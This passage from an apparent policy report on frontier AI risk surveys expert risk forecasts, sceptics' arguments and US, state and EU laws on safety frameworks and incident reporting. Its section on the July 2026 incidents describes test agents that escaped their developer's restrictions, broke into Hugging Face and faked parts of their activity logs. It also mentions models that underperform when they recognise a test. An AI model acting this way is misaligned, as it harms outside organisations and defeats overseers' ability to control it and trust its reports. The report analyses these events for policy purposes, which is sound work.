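| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute, experts |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |

The rows mix different people, dates and statistics, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The first row stands apart because experts and superforecasters both think a disaster on that scale is more likely than not. Further down the table, typical estimates are lower and individual estimates vary widely, but few groups treat the chance of even the worst outcomes as negligible.

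US bills and state laws generally define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That is close to the first row, with a lower threshold for damage. Legislators who want to prevent incidents of that size can point to agreement that they are coming, without taking a position on extinction. Citing extinction would mean relying on numbers that are in dispute, since informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

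People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so agreeing on the size of the risk would not settle what to do about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents what chance of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About a third put the limit below 1%, and 12% put it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. These answers reflect values as well as beliefs about AI, so better evidence would only partly change them.

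### Why informed people differ

Some of the apparent disagreement among experts reflects uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the early rounds of the institute's panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They attributed about half of the variation in its forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if all the experts came to the same view.

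**Speed of progress.** In the institute's ninth round, the median expert's estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Two people who agree on how dangerous a given system would be can therefore differ widely on the risk because they expect that system at different times. The national security practitioners' median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the expert panel's median was 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the 18-year gap.

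Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress on some questions that have since been resolved. In spring 2026 the institute's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Kestin and Soares note that AI also became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Anyone who now thinks rapid progress is more likely than they did in the spring should also raise their overall estimate of the risk, even if they think each level of capability is only as dangerous as they did before.

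**Difficulty of alignment.** In the 2023 survey, 57% of researchers thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Most did not think it was more valuable to work on than other problems, perhaps because they expected ordinary research to solve it or expected it to matter only later. One reason for optimism, which Kestin put to Soares at the Harvard event, is that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want. Pessimists answer that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. Experiments on today's models provide some evidence but cannot settle the dispute, because it concerns systems that nobody has built.

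Both optimists and pessimists on the institute's panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to respond. They differed on what would happen after the first serious accident. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. That would require people to notice a warning and act on it. The national security practitioners split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would precede AI of human-level generality, and several added that the government has no process for deciding how to respond to such signs.

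Forecasters can't estimate the chance of losing control of superhuman AI by counting past cases, as engineers can with floods, because there are none. They have to choose a comparison instead, and the choice largely determines the answer. AI looks very unlikely to end civilisation if they compare it with electricity or the internet, but it looks dangerous if they compare it with the arrival of a more capable species. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about risks such as cybercrime.

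The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compares the forecasts of 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and their skill may not carry over to longer-range questions like this. But the experts' record on such questions is no better, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its dangers. The dispute is about unprecedented events, and the superforecasters are not complacent about AI in general. Those on the 2026 panel were, if anything, slightly more worried than the experts about a disaster with 50 deaths.

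In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research may make people more worried, but it is equally possible that worry leads them to read it. The Harvard lecture offers weak evidence for both explanations. Afterwards, 60% of attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

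### The sceptics' case

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offer the most developed alternative to the fear of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in their sense can still be important, but it is a tool that people will absorb and shape rather than a separate species that might displace them.

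Narayanan and Kapoor expect new AI capabilities to take decades to affect the economy, because companies must first build products around them, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They also deny that any threshold of capability would bring sudden upheaval. If they are right, society will have time to notice problems and correct them, as it did with earlier technologies.

In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that attackers need not wait for organisations to adapt, so they do not claim that slow adoption protects anyone from criminals. Their argument about misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence. A model that finds security flaws helps both those who fix software and those who break into it, so the harm depends on who uses it sooner and better. They would therefore put most effort into resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They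 doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, because AI has no equivalent of the hard-to-obtain enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require, and rivals can match leading models within months.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, and that putting a figure on speculation makes it look like knowledge. The evidence on question wording supports them here. However, a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small, which is also a guess. The objection weakens precise claims more than the general claim that the risk deserves attention.

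In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson takes up Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of AI with earlier technologies. By their summary, he agrees that AI's economic effects have been gradual so far, but thinks its dangers are unusual because new abilities emerge that even developers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting a technology because of harms that have not yet happened requires a stronger justification, especially when resilience might deal with the same harms with less burden on everyone else.

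A harder problem for their view is that loss of control can also happen before adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included a model that OpenAI had not released. It did damage to an outside organisation before any customer had bought it or any company had reorganised around it. Slow diffusion limits how much of the economy an AI system affects, but it does little to limit what the system can do from inside the laboratory that built it.

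Other sceptics argue that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, notes that the same systems that could design a virus could also design a vaccine, and might help with asteroids, climate change and famine. The argument is reasonable, but the institute's experts did not expect AI to reduce other dangers by much. With rapid progress, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves roughly 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the AI figure was 2%, or about 30% of the total, which again leaves roughly 5%. This comparison is rough because medians do not subtract exactly. The essay also calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems, so doubt about extinction does not imply opposition to regulation.

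Some critics question whose opinions should count. In autumn 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the media accepted such claims because the people making them build the technology. The objection is fair for individual estimates, because building models teaches people how models behave but not how armies, courts or hospitals will respond to them. It applies less to the broader surveys, whose participants include forecasters, officials and specialists in law and policy. Many of them also foresee serious harm, though they tend to give lower odds of extinction.

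The July breach did not persuade the sceptics. The law professor Kate Klonick, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), argued that self-serving hype about the incident was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. An article from the University of Sydney blamed OpenAI's poor security and said that the models had simply optimised for the test they were given. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic replied that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Much of this dispute is about how to describe what happened. A system that competently pursues a high score by breaking into someone else's servers fits the definition of misaligned behaviour, even if it did not wake up or rebel. The poor security that let it out does not explain why it tried to get out.

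When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them moved towards the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told these new supporters that one product was a poor reason to change their minds. The same caution applies to a single alarming incident, but less well to a series of incidents or to capabilities that keep arriving ahead of forecasts.

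Narayanan's position in 2026 is more moderate than the label "sceptic" suggests. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he calls threats to humanity's existence a valid worry and says he is glad that people are researching them, though he still expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. The philosopher Dan Williams conceded more in November. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks the superintelligence view into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction includes a claim about where AI is heading and another about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can accept the direction and dispute the speed. That disagreement is narrower than the one in 2023, when many critics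 thought the whole subject was science fiction.

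## Deciding which developers are covered and what they must publish

Most laws and bills on frontier AI begin with disclosure, so drafters first have to decide which companies are covered and what they must disclose. Lawmakers usually decide which companies are covered by setting a threshold for training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ operations for the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026 and that its sponsors have since revised.

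The American threshold is ten times the European one. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the European safety rules cover it but the American ones do not. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

### Compute, revenue, spending or tested capability

California's SB 53 offers sensible criteria for comparing the possible tests. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

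Training compute does well on the first two points, since a developer can calculate it in advance, but badly on the third, because outsiders can usually only estimate it. The American texts count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But their wording leaves unclear whether a small firm that adapts someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer itself.

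Revenue is easy to check, at least for listed companies, but it has little to do with danger. Legislators use it to spare small firms the paperwork. Spending on AI is a better guide to which companies are near the frontier, because training a leading model is expensive, but the measure depends on what counts as AI spending. The FRONTIER Act includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a company that invests heavily in safety moves slightly closer to the stricter tiers.

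Tested capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but it fails California's first criterion because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer might also learn only after training that the law had applied to it from the start. And a model that recognises a test may underperform on it, which could keep its developer outside the law. Capability therefore works better as a supplement to compute than as a replacement. The EU law combines them by treating 10²⁵ operations as a presumption that a provider can contest, and by letting the European Commission designate a smaller model that is just as capable.

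### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers by the total revenue and AI spending of each developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. The total is recalculated on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
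| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; register; send the government summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the duties are cumulative, so a company in the top tier must also meet those of every lower tier.

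Suppose a developer has trained a model above the compute threshold and, over the last three years, has earned $2 billion and spent $6 billion on AI. It meets both tests for the large tier and neither test for the very large tier. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. It does not need an IVO, which would judge whether the framework itself is good enough.

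If the same company doubled its spending to $12 billion while its revenue stayed at $2 billion, it would still need no IVO, because a developer has to pass both tests to enter a tier. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not even count as large. It would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

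The state laws have the same gap. They impose the framework duty only on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, whatever those developers spend. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 avoids the problem by covering a developer that passes *either* a revenue test or a spending test. Replacing "both" with "either" in the federal bill would bring in the well-funded laboratory with no customers. It would also bring in any company with $50 million in revenue that had trained a model above the threshold, so the drafter would have to raise the revenue figure too.

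According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the sponsors' discussion draft of June 2026 applied the $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, which would have left a laboratory without sales entirely outside the law. The draft also required an IVO for all large developers. The July bill covers laboratories without sales in its lowest tier, but requires an IVO for far fewer companies.

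The three-year window makes the spending test harder to avoid. A company that spends $300 million, $350 million and $400 million in successive years meets the test with a total of $1.05 billion, even though it never spends close to $1 billion in a single year.

### What the thresholds miss

Some capable models take less compute to train than the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's law would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even though government testers found them far more vulnerable than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking and to users talking them out of their safeguards. As training methods improve, more models will reach dangerous capabilities with compute below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and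 that the state may then need another law.

The publication rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally. The American texts require a developer to publish a report only when it deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research therefore never has to publish a report on it. This omission has mattered more since July, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face turned out to include a model OpenAI had not released.

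Legislators have partly filled the gap. Large developers must cover decisions about internal use in their frameworks, and must send the government a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California also requires the framework to address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement, though officials could add one when they write minimum requirements for frameworks. Neither law requires smaller frontier developers to send this summary.

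The federal bill also lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the official set each threshold to include the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover the new model.

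The one-way rule assures small companies that an agency cannot extend its own reach without a vote in Congress. It also lets the agency narrow coverage as computing gets cheaper, which would otherwise bring more and more ordinary developers under the law. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, argues that an agency must be able to adjust which developers a federal law covers, because Congress can take years to amend a statute even when everyone agrees on the change. Rigid definitions are less of a problem in California because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. State officials can recommend changes to the thresholds but cannot make them. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the state's attorney general rulemaking power, but legislators removed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

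A drafter worried about agency overreach could allow the agency to lower the threshold only within a fixed range, or let reductions take effect only if the legislature does not object within a set period. Either would preserve most of the protection for small firms without fixing a threshold that is already becoming outdated.

### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is the model for the other American texts. Its central duty falls on large developers, which must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites, and then implement and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

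1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
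7. securing the files of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

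A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can include all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model.

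Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. They do not have to show the original to the state. The FRONTIER Act is stricter and requires developers to send the government an unredacted copy.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The federal bill would ban only statements in transparency reports that the developer knew were inaccurate, so it would not cover a misleading claim in a framework or at a press conference.

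Large developers that break these rules, including by failing to follow their own frameworks, face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report but face no fine under this law if they don't.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user, provided that the harm could pass the law's minimum for casualties or damage. A large developer therefore has to explain how it handles that possibility, but it does not have to keep its models controllable or hold back a model that it thinks it might lose control of. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that, for any risk the law covers, a company could identify a substantial danger from a model already in use and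 have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York began with a tougher bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. It covered companies based on how much they spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace the spending test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue and to reduce the penalties, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027.

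The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It copies California's ten matters and its definition of catastrophic risk, so it treats loss of control the same way. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each matter, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. The difference could be significant because New York also gives a new state office power to write rules and consider further reporting requirements, which the office could use to demand more than a few vague paragraphs.

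New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to share the cost of administering the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's ten matters almost word for word. It also requires large developers to hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the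 developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Neither the framework duty nor the audit duty starts until January 2028.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for the content of frameworks, since a company that writes one detailed framework for New York has largely satisfied the other two states' requirements. The laws differ more in their deadlines, their auditing requirements and the officials who receive the paperwork.

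### The European Union

The EU's rules apply to providers, meaning companies that put a model on the market, whatever their revenue. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission's list of those risks includes loss of control, alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

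The European duty on loss of control is stronger than the American ones. European rules require a provider to address the risk, whereas California requires a developer to describe its approach and follow it. The Commission's list also sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. But the public sees less of the evidence under the European rules, because much of the documentation goes to officials and business customers.

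Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that refuses the code must still obey the law and find its own way to prove that it does.

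The duties on model providers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Legislators have delayed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but did not change the date for model providers.

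The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers the Commission has not named, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Enforcement appears to be at the evidence-gathering stage, since Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dated 2 December, still relies on these first letters for signs of what the office expects.

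| Law | Whom it covers | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; framework only if revenue exceeded $500 million last year | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Annual audit from 2028 | As in New York |
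| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; safety duties above 10²⁵ | The Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | Above 10²⁶; framework only above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Annual audit, plus an IVO for very large developers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

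The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million in California and about $300 million in Europe. Under the federal bill, the same company could also owe about $300 million if it failed to publish a required framework for 300 days.

### A safe harbour for the safest models

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks lawmakers should reward good practice instead of prescribing it. In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, identify the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk and name the models that meet them. A developer whose model met the standard for, say, cybersecurity would gain a safe harbour from liability under state law for harms in that category. When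 one company improved its practices, CAISI would raise the standard for every company.

Liccardo starts from the premise that nobody understands neural networks well enough for fixed rules to contain their risks. He calls publishing safety protocols and test results a good first step, but says it should offer little reassurance because the tests are unreliable. Developers do understand competition and lawsuits, so a government can get them to compete on safety by offering a safe harbour from liability. His plan also needs no size threshold, because a small company with a cheap but capable model would have the same reason to seek the safe harbour as a large one.

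But if tests are too unreliable to support regulation, as Liccardo argues, CAISI will struggle to tell which models are safest, and its mistakes would deprive injured people of their claims under state law. The standard is also relative, so if every developer handles loss of control badly, the one that handles it least badly still earns the protection. Protection from lawsuits may be worth little to a company in a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Liccardo recognises that politicians could pressure CAISI to favour particular firms, and he wants the law to shield it from them.

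A liability shield can also be much easier to earn. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. That would reward a company for having a document, whereas Liccardo would require it to match the best performance in the industry. His approach is better for the public if someone can measure that performance.

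### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Most published frameworks came before the disclosure laws, so their existence does not show that the laws work. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and California's legislators wrote into the law that the major developers were already doing so voluntarily. The legislators hoped to change the behaviour of the rest and to make the documents consistent enough to compare. Showing that the law has changed conduct would require evidence that companies publish more than they otherwise would, or keep promises they would otherwise have broken.

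In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent this. The law penalizes a large developer for breaking its framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expects to break a commitment can withdraw it first.

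Disclosure did give critics evidence to use, and the November statement against the company cited the change. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a pause by one company achieves little while its rivals carry on, and that openly withdrawing a pledge is better than keeping it on paper while ignoring it. Both points are fair, but they mean that a commitment in a safety framework shows what a company intends now and is weak evidence of what it will do when keeping the commitment becomes expensive.

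The duty to comply also gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vague. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to stop training when a model passes a specified test than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 would not stop a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. New York's demand for detail and the federal bill's minimum requirements both address this problem, but they would work only if officials were willing to reject a poor framework.

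The clearest figures on compliance come from Europe. When the AI Office sent its first requests, a year after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, more than 30 companies had neither published one nor joined the office's informal talks about compliance. The Commission could not fine them during that year. This suggests that many companies will ignore a disclosure duty while it carries no penalty, but it is weaker evidence about the leading developers' safety work, because the missing documents concerned copyright and training data. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

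Nobody in California routinely checks whether developers follow their frameworks. The attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which the legislature based SB 53, had warned that transparency alone is not enough, citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding of evidence they already had. In their November 2026 study of the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and they treat how detailed frameworks should be as a choice the state has yet to make. Some contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports, so the contributors know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

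Better evidence should arrive soon, because from 1 January 2027 the state must publish annual reports on the safety incidents it has reviewed and on what whistleblowers have told the attorney general. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, which protects the people and companies involved but will make it hard for anyone outside government to tell which developers kept to their frameworks.

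## Reporting failures to the government

Incident reports describe the dangerous failures that happen despite the plans in developers' safety frameworks. A legislator writing a reporting rule has to decide what counts as an incident, whether it must have hurt anyone, whether failures during tests count, and whom the developer must tell and how soon. The best-known AI failure so far is a hard case for all of these choices. It began in a company's own test and injured nobody, and California's reporting law did not cover it.

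### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models ran as agents without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

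Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made the incident public.

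In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident because agents had caused an outage. The leaders of that response did not realise how the agents were communicating, and testing resumed.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into outsiders' systems, but only OpenAI's clearly overcame their developer's controls.

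### What counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act, in its July text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

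SB 53 has the same four categories, but loss of control and tampering with or stealing weights count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under this law to tell California until the theft led to death or injury. Requiring harm prevents trivial reports, but it also excludes early warnings that would help officials prevent the harm.

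Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a broader bill on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. They would also have to report thefts of model weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success. The bill also covers some capabilities, such as a model's ability to help people build biological weapons or to automate AI research unprompted, even if nothing has gone wrong. A near miss counts if it could have done serious damage and only luck, or another factor unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented the damage. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the law covers, mainly by what the models can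 do.

Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, and it would require companies to report incidents to the department. These include loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system that the company offers to others.

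Requiring companies to report every red-team success as an incident would discourage testing, which is a good reason to treat tests differently. But the most capable models spend months in training and testing before anyone outside the company uses them, so a blanket exclusion leaves out the period when developers know least about them.

| Rule | Must someone be hurt? | Do failures in tests count? | Normal deadline and recipient |
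|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, for loss of control and theft of weights | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | 15 days, California Office of Emergency Services |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No | As in SB 53 | 72 hours, Commerce Department |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Yes, with a narrow exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit | 7 days, Commerce Department |
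| AI Kill Switch Act | Not for loss of control | No | 15 days, Department of Homeland Security |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 24-hour report goes to law enforcement. New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

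### The July cases under each rule

California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or suffered bodily injury, so the law's loss-of-control category did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also cites an exclusion for safety evaluations as a reason the law did not apply. But that exclusion covers only deception in a test meant to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking.

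Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which arguably deceived the developer. If so, the duty to report would depend on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state evidently thought it did not, or read the category differently. Anthropic's case had no casualties either, and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover it.

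Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to the Commerce Department, but this depends on what "loss of control" means, and the bill doesn't define it. The incident meets the UN panel's broad definition but not the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company's lawyers would presumably prefer the stricter one. Anthropic's case is even less certain, because its models acted on real companies but may otherwise have done roughly what they were told to do in the test.

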